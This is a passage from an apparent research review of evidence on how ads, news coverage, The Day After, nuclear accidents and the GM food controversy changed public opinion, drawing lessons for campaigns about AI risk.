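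*Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* (Breza and colleagues, 2021) reports a third experiment, which tested an easier request. Doctors and nurses recorded short videos urging Facebook users to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas. The researchers randomly assigned 820 American counties to heavy or light advertising before Thanksgiving, and most of them again before Christmas. Phone location data showed that people in the heavily advertised counties reduced their travel in the three days before each holiday by about 1 percentage point more than people in the lightly advertised ones. The share who left home on the holiday itself did not change.

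People may also remember an advertisement without changing their views much. *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico* used Meta's experiments to assess five vaccine campaigns. The most memorable one raised the share of people who recalled the advertising by 11.6 points. The campaigns that increased the perceived importance of vaccination raised it by only 1.4 to 3.2 points, and none of them reduced concern about side effects. An AI campaign that reports how many people remember its advertisements is therefore reporting the outcome that is easiest to change.

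### Climate advertisements for Republicans

Most of the vaccine campaigns spent little per person on huge audiences. Matthew Goldberg, Abel Gustafson, Seth Rosenthal and Anthony Leiserowitz tested a more concentrated approach in a 2021 paper on Republicans and climate change. Republicans are a difficult audience on this subject. In a survey cited by The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, 10% of Republicans and people who lean Republican called climate change a top concern, compared with 49% on the Democratic side.

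The researchers ran online videos for a month in two competitive congressional districts, Missouri's 2nd and Georgia's 7th. They chose them for their mix of Democrats and Republicans, according to Good Morning America's *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis*. An advertising company used statistical models to find conservatives with middling views on climate change. It then showed them the videos as often as possible in selected ZIP codes, according to the environmental news site Grist.

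The researchers surveyed 1,600 people in the districts. *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021), a news report on the study, says that Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change rose by several percentage points. Many also became convinced that humans cause climate change.

The climate campaign's effect of several points is much larger than the 0.55 points in the vaccine experiments. The campaign had persuadable viewers, messages written for them and a month of repetition, any of which could explain the difference. The estimate is also much less precise. If half of the 1,600 people lived where the videos ran, a simple comparison of the two halves would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The method seems worth testing in an AI campaign, but it might not produce the same result.

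Goldberg and his co-authors also warn that changing basic beliefs about climate change does not always change behaviour or support for policies. That matters for AI campaigns, most of which want new laws.

### Election advertising

Researchers have run more field experiments on election campaigns than on almost any other kind of persuasion. The Texas experiment by Gerber and colleagues used about $2 million of television and radio advertising for Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for re-election as governor. The main television advertisement showed landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry said he was proud of Texas. It was meant to create a good feeling about him and gave viewers little information.

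Interviewers called voters every day and asked about the candidates without mentioning the advertising. J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* reports that Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in the weeks when the television advertisements ran, but that the effect was −0.17 points in the following week. The radio advertisements had no significant effect at any time.

The decay may have been a little slower than these numbers suggest. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) gives the later estimate a margin of error of about 2.8 points, so the effect after a week could have been 2.6 points, or about half of the original. J-PAL says that the effect had vanished by the primary election in March.

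Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments and similar studies of American campaigns. The studies covered mail, phone calls, visits to voters' homes, and television and online advertising. The last column of the table shows 95% confidence intervals.

| Setting | Average effect (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | +0.13 | −0.29 to +0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | +2.13 | −0.20 to +4.45 |
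| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to +1.35 |
| Party primaries | +4.51 | −1.40 to +10.42 |
| Ballot measures | +3.23 | +1.44 to +5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 points means a campaign persuades about 1 in 800 of the voters it contacts, which Kalla and Broockman treat as zero. They then ran nine experiments on door-to-door canvassing with the group Working America, and the average effect was again zero. These results are hard to attribute to voters ignoring the message, because a canvasser had spoken to them in person.

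These results are compatible with those of the vaccine experiments. The top of the range for general elections is 0.55 points, the same as the average effect of the vaccine advertisements. Athey and colleagues could call 0.55 points a success because they had 1.5 million survey responses and very cheap advertising. An effect that small would not justify the cost of paying canvassers to knock on doors.

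There is also little evidence on advertising near a general election. Only four of the 29 estimates in the first row of the table concern television or online advertisements, and none is precise enough to rule out an effect of 1 point. Kalla and Broockman say their best guess for the effect of these media is zero, but they have less evidence for it.

In a 2020 paper in *Science Advances*, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested whether a small average effect hides a few very effective advertisements. During the 2016 presidential campaign, they ran 59 survey experiments on 49 real advertisements with 34,000 participants. The average advertisement changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Attack advertisements did about as well as positive ones, and the effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents. These results are a good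 reason to doubt that clever editing will give an AI campaign many times the usual effect. However, many of the advertisements concerned Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, about whom voters already had unusually firm opinions.

Targeting has helped in a few elections. In one study in the meta-analysis, mail raised support by 3.9 points among voters the campaign had individually identified as persuadable. But the campaign found them through a survey that most voters do not answer, so it could not have reached many people this way.

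### Why unfamiliar subjects are different

Kalla and Broockman argue that an advertisement can persuade by giving people new information or by reminding them of something they already know. By the end of a general election, most voters have heard both sides and the information they care to remember. Most can also decide how to vote from the party label on the ballot, so one more message adds very little.

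In ballot measures, voters decide on a law directly, often on a subject they have rarely thought about and with no party label beside it. The larger effect, about 3 points, fits the argument. But ballot measures differ from general elections in both familiarity and party labels, so the comparison can't show which matters more.

*Antidiscrimination Interventions, Political Ads on Transgender Rights, and Public Opinion* cites earlier work which found that political messages have their largest effects on issues of low importance to the public. Its explanation is that people know less about these issues and have less settled attitudes. The vaccine experiments are consistent with this, since the advertisements did more to tell people where to get vaccinated than to make them willing to do it.

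Many people have probably heard some version of the warning that advanced AI could escape human control or kill everyone, since it has had years of worldwide news coverage. They are less likely to know what a particular bill would require, which safety tests a company has run or what those tests found. I therefore expect advertisements about specific facts and proposals to have larger effects than advertisements that repeat the general warning.

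A voter who has no opinion about a licensing rule for AI companies may adopt one as soon as a party leader supports or opposes it. This gives campaigns a reason to act before the parties take positions, but evidence from general elections suggests that early effects fade once the parties start arguing.

Opponents can also take advantage of an unfamiliar subject. If a campaign can move opinion on an AI bill by 3 points, a technology company with a larger advertising budget can probably move it back. The experiments do not capture this reply, because they randomise individual people and an opponent cannot answer only those in the treatment group. They measure what an advertisement does while everything else stays the same, which is often not the case once a campaign starts to succeed.

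### Messages that last longer

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people to read newspaper opinion articles and surveyed them again later. They tested five articles on two groups, one of elites and one of the general public. Each article moved opinion on its subject by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale on average, and the effect lasted at least a month. Opinions on other subjects hardly moved, so the readers were probably not just becoming more agreeable.

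One explanation is that an article gives readers reasons they can remember and repeat, while Perry's advertisement conveyed a mood. Reading also takes more attention than watching a short advertisement. But the experiments differed in many other ways. Perry's viewers saw his advertisement at home, among other programmes, while participants in the article experiments read what the researchers gave them. The researchers also used convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country.

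For an AI campaign, the result supports longer formats that explain an argument, if the campaign can get people to finish them. It also suggests that persuasion doesn't always fade as quickly as it did in Texas. A funder should still ask for a follow-up survey after at least a month, because the rate of decay varies too much between existing studies to assume a standard one.

### News stories on random dates

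The effect of news coverage is hard to measure because newspapers cover subjects people are already discussing. King, Schneer and White (2017) solved this problem in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* by persuading news outlets to let them randomise when stories appeared.

The researchers recruited 48 outlets, most of them small, over nearly five years. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs. The journalists chose the subject and wrote the articles as they normally would, although the researchers could reject subjects outside the policy area. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and the articles ran in one of them, chosen at random. In the other week, the outlets carried on as usual. The researchers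 compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks.

The articles produced 13,166 additional posts over the week, equal to about 62.7% of the roughly 21,000 posts on a single ordinary day. An ordinary week would have had about 147,000 posts, so the articles raised the weekly total by roughly 9%. That is a large effect for about three articles in mostly small outlets. The effect was similar for men and women, for supporters of different parties and across regions.

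The articles also changed the opinions people expressed. The Harvard Gazette, the university's news service, reports that they could shift the balance of opinion in the national conversation by several percentage points. This does not necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind, because the balance would also shift if the articles encouraged people who already agreed with them to post more. People who post about politics are a small and unusual part of the public.

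More recent experiments suggest that news has a modest effect on private opinion. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with a major news outlet on subjects including crime and the economy. They tested how far a reputable outlet influences what citizens know and think, and they describe that influence as limited in their title. Gary King worked on both projects. Both results can be correct, because a news story might get people talking about a subject without changing what they think about it.

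### News coverage and advertising compared

None of these experiments compared news coverage with advertising directly. The vaccine experiments counted changed answers in a poll, and the news experiment counted posts on Twitter. There is no good way to convert one into the other, so nobody can say how much advertising would have the same effect as three articles.

The news experiment provides some support for using earned media to raise salience. A subject that people discuss in public is more likely to reach legislators, who can see the posts themselves. The stories cost the outlets' readers nothing and required no advertising budget from an advocacy group. Several small outlets publishing together had a measurable national effect, so a campaign may not need a famous newspaper.

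There are good reasons not to expect the same result for AI. The 11 policy areas were all long-standing national issues on which many people already had something to say, and AI was not among them. The journalists also wrote stories they thought newsworthy, whereas an advocacy group has to persuade editors to run its story and cannot control what the outlet publishes. Its staff may spend months on pitches that produce no stories, and that time is part of the cost of earned media.

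Advertising lets a campaign choose the wording, audience and date, which helps when the campaign has a specific request and a deadline. The evidence for buying advertisements is weaker if the aim is to keep the public thinking about AI risk for years.

The outlets in the news experiment promoted their articles as they usually would, including with paid advertisements on social media and Google, so some of the measured effect may have come from advertising. Promotion may matter even more for little-known outlets. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* reports that unfamiliar local and foreign news sources influence their readers about as much as established ones do, and that their influence is limited mainly because people avoid them. A campaign that gets a good article into an obscure publication might therefore benefit from spending some of its advertising budget on sending readers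 there.

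## Nuclear war on television and nuclear accidents in the news

Campaigns about AI existential risk ask people to worry about a catastrophe that has never happened. The closest precedent is *The Day After*, an American television film about nuclear war that ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. Researchers surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast, and President Ronald Reagan wrote about the film in his diary. The record on nuclear power is longer, because pollsters questioned Americans about it before and after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

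### A hundred million viewers

*The Day After* follows farmers, doctors and airmen around Lawrence, Kansas, and Kansas City as missiles strike and many of the survivors die of radiation sickness. About 100 million people watched it, according to *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's public reception. It reached 46% of households with a television and 62% of those watching anything at that hour. The audience was the largest for any television film up to then, exceeding forecasts of 30 million to 80 million.

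Free publicity explains part of this success. *Newsweek* put the film on its cover, and some psychiatrists advised people not to watch it alone. The television preacher Jerry Falwell demanded equal airtime for supporters of nuclear deterrence. Overpeck thinks the controversy made the audience larger.

Activists who wanted a "freeze" on nuclear weapons used the film to recruit, although they had not made it. They organised viewing parties and gave local groups kits for running them. Members of one organisation, Physicians for Social Responsibility, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Another activist boasted that ABC was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue".

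ABC spent $7 million on the film, or about 7 cents per viewer. The activists paid none of this, but they also had no control over the film. ABC cut a reference to American missiles in Europe that supporters of deterrence considered inflammatory. It also refused to sell one anti-nuclear group advertising time during the film or in the following 48 hours.

### What changed after the broadcast

*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) provides the most favourable evidence, from surveys of households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war became more salient, and people were more likely to say they intended to take part in activities against it. The increase in intention was clearest among those who had watched. However, people became less confident that their own political actions could help prevent a nuclear war. They rated their chances of surviving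 one lower, and fewer wanted to survive.

Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity, which is plausible, but other events could have had the same effect. The first new American missiles arrived in West Germany within days of the broadcast. Three weeks before it, the astronomer Carl Sagan had launched a campaign about "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would darken and freeze the planet. The survey had no comparison group that missed both the film and the news. It could also have underestimated the effect of the publicity, much of which came before the first interviews.

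A second study, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), used random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. Opinions on defence and nuclear war stayed much the same. The one surprise was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan, whose policies the film's director had wanted to discredit. Secretary of State George Shultz had appeared on ABC straight after the film to argue that it supported those policies, which may explain some of the effect.

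Whether viewers appeared more concerned about nuclear war after the film depends on the question they were asked. For *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting* (1984), Miller and Quarles interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 afterwards. They concluded that watching the film made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern. But viewers did not rate nuclear war as more important relative to inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad. The margin of error for the first group was about 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a modest change. Overpeck summarises a 1985 study by Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman as finding little effect on political views but a greater sense among many viewers that nuclear war was an important problem.

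| Outcome | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Naming nuclear war as a concern | Rose | Miller and Quarles; salience also rose in Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Importance relative to other issues | No detectable change | Miller and Quarles |
| Intention to act against nuclear war | Rose | Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Belief that one's own actions help | Fell | Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Views on weapons and defence | No substantial change | Crossen and colleagues |
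| Letters, calls and contact with activist groups | No new mass movement | Crossen and colleagues |

One reason policy views hardly moved may be that few people were left to persuade. By 1982, eight in ten people already supported a freeze in some polls. The film also contained no argument for one policy over another, and someone who accepted that nuclear war would be horrible could still think a large arsenal was the best way to prevent it. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) describes a similar result for *Amerika*, an ABC series about life under Soviet occupation with roughly the opposite politics. Before the series, 45% of those polled said the United States spent too much on its military, and 42% of viewers said so afterwards.

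The fall in people's belief that they could make a difference is more worrying for campaigners. Powell's master's thesis, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (2023), describes a 1986 study of American high-school seniors by Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman. They distinguished concern, meaning frequent worry about nuclear war, from despair, meaning a belief that annihilation was likely and that humanity would probably not survive. The two were uncorrelated. Concerned students were more interested in politics and more inclined to take part, while despairing students were less so. These are correlations, but they suggest that an AI campaign should measure despair separately from worry.

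Sagan tried to give frightened readers something to do. His article in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, included a box inviting them to write to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell notes that this was a small action compared with the catastrophe the article described. He also finds that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were falling by the time the article and the film appeared. But national polls are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. If half of all adults watched the film and it changed the views of 8% of viewers, the national figure would move 4 points, which is about the margin of error when comparing two polls of 1,000 people.

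Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns about AI risk, cite the 1989 study by Schofield and Pavelchak as evidence that the film raised salience and mobilised the public. The study supports the claim about salience, but it is weaker evidence of mobilisation because people often don't do what they tell interviewers they intend to do. When Crossen and colleagues looked at behaviour, including messages to the White House, Congress and anti-nuclear groups, they found no new public movement.

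*The Day After* prompted thousands of viewers to telephone the White House or ABC, and more than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence. But hundreds of thousands had already marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, before the film was made. The film gave an established movement an occasion to organise, but there is little sign that it created many new activists.

Trippenbach and colleagues also say that the film affected policy. Since the public's views on policy barely changed, that claim depends mainly on the film's effect on Reagan.

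### Reagan as a viewer

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David about six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". His reaction was that the country must do everything it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war", and deterrence was already his policy. In his *Diary Entry* for 18 November 1983, two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to present it as a reason to "keep on doing what we're doing".

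Craig (2023), in *How a TV Show Changed the Cold War*, argues that the film nonetheless helped change Reagan's policy. Soon after seeing it, Reagan attended a military briefing on nuclear war and wrote that the sequence of events it described resembled the one in the film. By early 1984 his speeches were more conciliatory and his administration was seeking closer contact with Moscow. Craig quotes the words "greatly depressed" from Reagan's diary but leaves out the next sentence, which is about deterrence.

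Historians disagree about how much Reagan changed. Beth Fischer argued in 1997 that he reversed course because he came to fear an accidental nuclear war, according to *Cold War Termination* (American Foreign Relations). She names three causes: the film, the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner, and Able Archer, a NATO exercise that Soviet leaders feared might be cover for a real attack. In *The Power of Movies, Then and Now*, Intondi (2024) gives the film and the freeze movement partial credit for the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

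However, Reagan had been open to talks before he saw the film. In February 1983 he readily agreed when Shultz suggested a meeting with the Soviet ambassador, and quiet diplomacy continued that spring and summer. After the broadcast he went ahead with deploying the new missiles in Europe. Overpeck finds that the film had no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. The treaty came four years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow.

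The film clearly affected Reagan emotionally, and it may have strengthened a change already under way. No evidence can isolate its effect, because he lived through several alarming events within a few weeks and we can't observe what he would have done without the film. His diary also shows that a powerful viewer can accept a warning and draw the opposite conclusion from the one activists want. An official frightened by a film about AI might decide that their country must build the most powerful systems before its rivals do.

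### Opinion on nuclear power after two accidents

Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive, got the idea for *The Day After* from *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. The thriller opened in March 1979, about two weeks before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, and researchers have not established that it killed anyone. In April 1986, the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months and spread radioactive material across Europe. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths start in the thousands.

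In a 1994 article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap reviewed three decades of American polls on nuclear power. In the mid-1970s, people who favoured building more plants far outnumbered those who opposed it. Support was already falling before the Three Mile Island accident and dropped sharply after it. By the early 1980s most Americans opposed new plants, and opposition rose again after Chernobyl. Many people who opposed new plants still expected the country to need nuclear power in future.

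The sociologist Allan Mazur proposed that the quantity of news coverage drives opposition to a technology. In work published from the early 1980s, he compared the number of news stories with polls on nuclear power and on adding fluoride to drinking water. Opposition tended to rise when coverage increased and fall when it declined, and he argued that this happens even if the stories are balanced. His explanation is that most readers notice experts arguing about whether a technology is safe and decide, without weighing the arguments, that it would be safer not to use it.

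If Mazur is right, almost any prolonged coverage of AI's dangers would increase concern, so campaigns need not control what journalists write. The long-run polls only partly support him. Opposition to nuclear power eased somewhat in the months after Three Mile Island, as the stories became less frequent. But it later grew into a majority, in years when the subject got much less attention than in the spring of 1979. Either people remember what they learned during a burst of coverage, or something else, such as rising construction costs, was turning them against nuclear power.

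In a 1989 paper in the *American Journal of Sociology*, William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced how television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns had presented nuclear power since 1945. They sorted the material into "packages", each with a central idea and its own stock images. A "progress" package, in which the peaceful use of nuclear energy brings prosperity, had almost no competition until the 1970s. Later packages presented nuclear power as a poor investment, as an industry that escaped public control or as a route to energy independence. In the "runaway" package, people have created something they can no longer control and must live with the consequences.

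The "runaway" package closely resembles warnings about loss of control over AI. Gamson and Modigliani treated media coverage and public opinion as parallel processes that influence each other, and did not claim that the package caused the decline in support for nuclear power. They also thought that asking people only whether they favour or oppose nuclear power hides a lot of ambivalence, because the same person can believe in progress and fear a runaway technology.

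### Separating the accident from its coverage

Almost everyone outside Pennsylvania learned about Three Mile Island through the media, so the accident must have affected national opinion mostly through news coverage. But the amount and tone of that coverage may not have mattered. People may have changed their minds because they learned that a serious accident was possible at a plant whose owners had called it safe, and one accurate report might have been enough for that.

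A good test would hold the accident constant and vary the coverage. The partial meltdown at the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966 allows a rough comparison with Three Mile Island in 1979. Gamson and Modigliani point out that the Fermi accident attracted very little media attention, and it provoked no national outcry. The contrast suggests that an accident alone does not change national opinion. But in 1966 there was also no strong movement against nuclear power, and officials had not advised anyone to evacuate. Coverage may also have been heavier in 1979 because the public was already more worried.

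*The China Syndrome* complicates the comparison further, because it primed audiences to think about a meltdown just before one occurred, and anti-nuclear protesters adopted it. Nobody knows how the public would have reacted to either the film or the accident alone. Gary King and his colleagues randomised the timing of ordinary news stories, but researchers cannot use that method for a meltdown.

### Did fear of nuclear power do harm?

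Some researchers argue that public fear of nuclear power led to more deaths than the accidents did. Air pollution from coal plants kills people every year, so replacing nuclear power with coal makes a country less safe. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied Germany's decision to close its reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. They found that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost electricity and that additional deaths from air pollution were the largest cost of the closures.

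Fear was only one reason that countries built fewer reactors. American utilities were already cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and construction was becoming more expensive. They eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the accident at Three Mile Island. France kept building reactors after both accidents. Critics can answer that fear also raised costs by prompting new rules and lawsuits that delayed construction, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the American decline this explains.

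Public concern also had benefits. After Three Mile Island, regulators required better training for operators, and the industry set up an organisation to inspect its own plants and share lessons from mistakes. Any serious accident these changes prevented should count as a benefit, but estimates of deaths from closing reactors usually leave this out because accidents that did not happen are hard to count.

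Fear does seem to have had a large effect in some countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the year after Chernobyl, and Italy had closed all its plants by 1990. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 while it was still burning coal. The critics' argument is strong in those cases and fits the theory of social amplification.

AI campaigners can reply that the comparison assumes what it needs to prove. Researchers can count the deaths from nuclear power and from coal, and coal causes more, but they have no such count for advanced AI. If the risk of extinction is even a few per cent, delaying useful products for several years could be justified. But the nuclear case also shows that public fear does not necessarily restrict a technology's most dangerous uses. Italy gave up its nuclear power stations after Chernobyl, while the United States and the Soviet Union still had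 tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. A frightened public could likewise push legislators to restrict familiar AI products that pose little existential risk, while companies continue their most dangerous research out of public view.

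## Genetically modified food and nanotechnology in the press

Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power after reactor accidents abroad, but much of Europe turned against genetically modified (GM) food without any accident. GM food comes from plants, animals or microbes whose genes scientists have altered directly, such as soya that survives a weedkiller. Nobody has shown that eating it made anyone ill, yet by 1999 British food companies were removing it from their products and European governments had stopped approving new GM crops. A few years later nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, attracted similar warnings, but most people took little notice.

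### How Britain turned against GM food

*The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), prepared for a House of Lords inquiry, analysed coverage in 11 national newspapers and four BBC programmes. It found little early hostility to GM food. In the 1990s British shops sold cheese made with an enzyme from GM yeast, and two supermarket chains sold GM tomato paste. Some campaign groups objected, but customers bought both.

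Two events in 1996 changed this. In March the health minister announced that a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, had most likely come from beef infected with BSE ("mad cow disease"). That autumn, shipments of North American soya arrived with GM and conventional beans mixed. Shoppers could avoid GM tomato paste because it was labelled, but soya goes into many processed foods, and soon most people would be eating some GM soya without knowing it. Friends of the Earth, the Consumers' Association and the Soil Association, then an obscure body for organic farmers, formed an informal coalition against GM food.

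In 1998 the frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-label products, and the Prince of Wales called for a public debate. That August a television documentary featured Arpad Pusztai, a scientist who said that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. He had not published the work, and his institute suspended him.

The *Daily Mail* launched a campaign against GM food on 6 February 1999, and the *Independent on Sunday* followed a day later. On 12 February the *Guardian* printed a letter, arranged by an environmental organisation, from about 20 scientists supporting Pusztai. For the next eight to ten days GM food was the lead story in the national press and on television. The opposition leader demanded a moratorium, and Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside the prime minister's house. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged Pusztai's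 experiments flawed that June, after the worst of the publicity was over.

Durant and Lindsey attribute the tone of the coverage to a split between newspapers that campaigned and newspapers that reported. Both groups included tabloids and serious papers. Before February, about a third of the articles in the campaigning papers were commentary, while the other papers published no commentary. Over the whole period, political journalists wrote roughly a third of the news stories, and science and technology correspondents wrote a tenth.

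The campaigning papers raised most of the new issues, but their editors had picked a cause they believed readers already supported. The *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Express* were also competing for circulation. Durant and Lindsey argue that the press and the public each pushed the other further, and decline to say which led. They also think that some other event might have set off the controversy if the letter had not.

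That limits what an advocacy group can learn from the letter. It cost almost nothing and preceded a huge amount of coverage, but public unease had been growing for more than two years and several newspapers were already committed. The same letter might have received little coverage in 1995.

### Which changes in opinion lasted

*The Media and Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) measured British attitudes to GM food before, during and after a rise in reporting. People thought GM food was riskier as coverage increased and less risky as it declined. Their view of its benefits also worsened, but it did not recover. Trust in the regulators did not change.

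This evidence is useful because researchers seldom have a survey from before a surge in media coverage. It still has no comparison group, since that spring's coverage was national. Frewer and colleagues read the results as support for Kasperson and colleagues' social amplification of risk framework. However, research published at about the same time by HSE (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that the framework raises good questions but does not fully explain how the media affect people, who interpret news in the light of their own concerns.

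The lasting drop in perceived benefits may be the more important finding. The first GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects but offered shoppers no benefit they could see or taste. Someone who decided in 1999 that the crops were useless had no reason to reconsider, even after public alarm had faded.

Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, found that support for GM food across Europe fell from about six in ten people with a definite opinion in 1996 to about half in 1999. By 2002 support had partly recovered in Britain but fallen further in France and Italy. These figures leave out the many undecided people, so they make opinion look firmer than it was. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, in *Biotechnology and the European public*, nonetheless found widespread opposition in much of Europe.

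### The moratorium and its causes

After October 1998, European governments approved no new GM crops for several years. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block further approvals until the European Union (EU) had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. People called this a de facto moratorium because no law banned GM crops. The EU adopted the rules in 2003 and ended the moratorium in May 2004 by approving a variety of GM sweetcorn.

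Press coverage does not fit the dates well as an explanation for the European result. Approvals stopped about four months before the storm in the British press, and the British government, which defended GM food throughout, was not among the five that blocked them. Europeans and Americans also differed before the storm. Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues (1999), in *Worlds apart?*, used surveys from 1996 and 1997 and an analysis of press coverage and policy since 1984. They found that Americans already supported GM food more and had much greater confidence in their regulators. Europeans did at least as well on questions about basic biology, so ignorance was not the reason, but more of them held alarming beliefs, for example that eating GM fruit could change a person's own genes.

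Press coverage probably deepened and sped up the reaction in Britain. The hypothesis that the amount of coverage itself increases opposition fits the rise and fall in perceived risk, but not the lasting fall in perceived benefits.

Another explanation is that the BSE scandal had destroyed trust, after ministers had spent years telling the public that beef was safe. Julia Moore, a policy scholar whose argument appears in The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*, attributes much of Europe's resistance to a loss of confidence in science that had nothing directly to do with genetic engineering. In January 1999, a quarter of British press articles on GM food already mentioned BSE or a related term. This explanation is consistent with the finding that coverage left trust in regulators unchanged, since trust may already have been low. Austria is harder to explain this way, because more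 than a fifth of its voters signed a petition against genetic engineering in April 1997, over four years before the country recorded its first case of BSE.

Retailers help explain why a temporary alarm had permanent effects. The supermarket chain Iceland rejected GM products ten months before the press storm. *GM Foods* (Birks, 2000), written for the supplements trade, reported that other large chains refused to stock them in 1999. Supermarkets could switch to conventional soya at modest cost, and none wanted to be the last to sell "Frankenstein food". Once the products had gone, shoppers could not get used to them. But the retailers were responding to their customers, so this explanation depends on one of the others.

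Some Americans suspected that Europe was protecting its farmers. By 2000 American farmers grew over half their soya from GM seed, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology, so a European ban hurt them more than it hurt their European competitors. *The Politics of Genetically Engineered Foods*, by Bereano and Kraus, two critics of the technology, also treats the dispute as partly a clash of economic interests. But Europe stood to lose biotechnology companies too. The British firm Zeneca had developed the tomato paste, and the government had promised the industry £13 million weeks before the controversy. Trade interests may explain why some governments gave in to public opinion so readily, but they don't explain why the public objected.

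No study separates the effects of these causes. The most plausible account is that BSE and the mixing of GM soya with conventional soya created the opposition, the press intensified it, and retailers and governments then made decisions that outlasted the fear. If so, a campaign need not keep people worried for ever, provided it secures a lasting decision while they are worried.

### Opinions about an unfamiliar technology

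The GM dispute alarmed nanotechnology researchers. Dietram Scheufele, a communication scholar, urged them to take their case to the mainstream media before opponents did, according to UW–Madison's *Study examines public attitudes on nanotechnology*. His advice drew on one of the first national surveys of American opinion on nanotechnology, conducted by telephone with 706 adults in 2004.

Scheufele and Lewenstein (2005), in *The public and nanotechnology*, found that people formed opinions about nanotechnology without the relevant scientific knowledge, relying on mental shortcuts that often came from the media. Most coverage at the time was favourable, and people who followed the news more tended to be more supportive. The survey was conducted only once, so it can't show that the news caused their support.

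Many scientists nevertheless assumed that the public would come to like nanotechnology as it learned more, because the few people who already knew about it were the most enthusiastic. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this with an online experiment on 1,862 American adults, over 80% of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Of those who knew something, 81% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 47% of the rest.

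But people familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private gun ownership and pornography, which learning about nanotechnology would not explain. Kahan and colleagues concluded that some earlier trait, such as an individualistic outlook, led these people both to learn about nanotechnology and to approve of it. An earlier trait could likewise explain any survey result showing that people who know more about AI are more worried, or less worried, than everyone else.

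### The same information, opposite reactions

About 1,500 of the participants read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its benefits, such as stronger materials and new medical treatments, and a paragraph on its possible risks, such as harm from breathing in the particles. Everyone then said whether the benefits or the risks were greater, on a scale from 1 (risks much greater) to 4 (benefits much greater). Earlier polls had questioned the same people before and after informing them, so some people may have changed their answers because they thought they were expected to. Using separate groups avoided this problem.

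Kahan and colleagues had also asked 30 questions about values. Individualists want society to leave people and markets alone, while communitarians put more weight on collective needs. Hierarchs are comfortable with differences in rank and authority, and egalitarians are not.

| Group | Average with definition only | Average with balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
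| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
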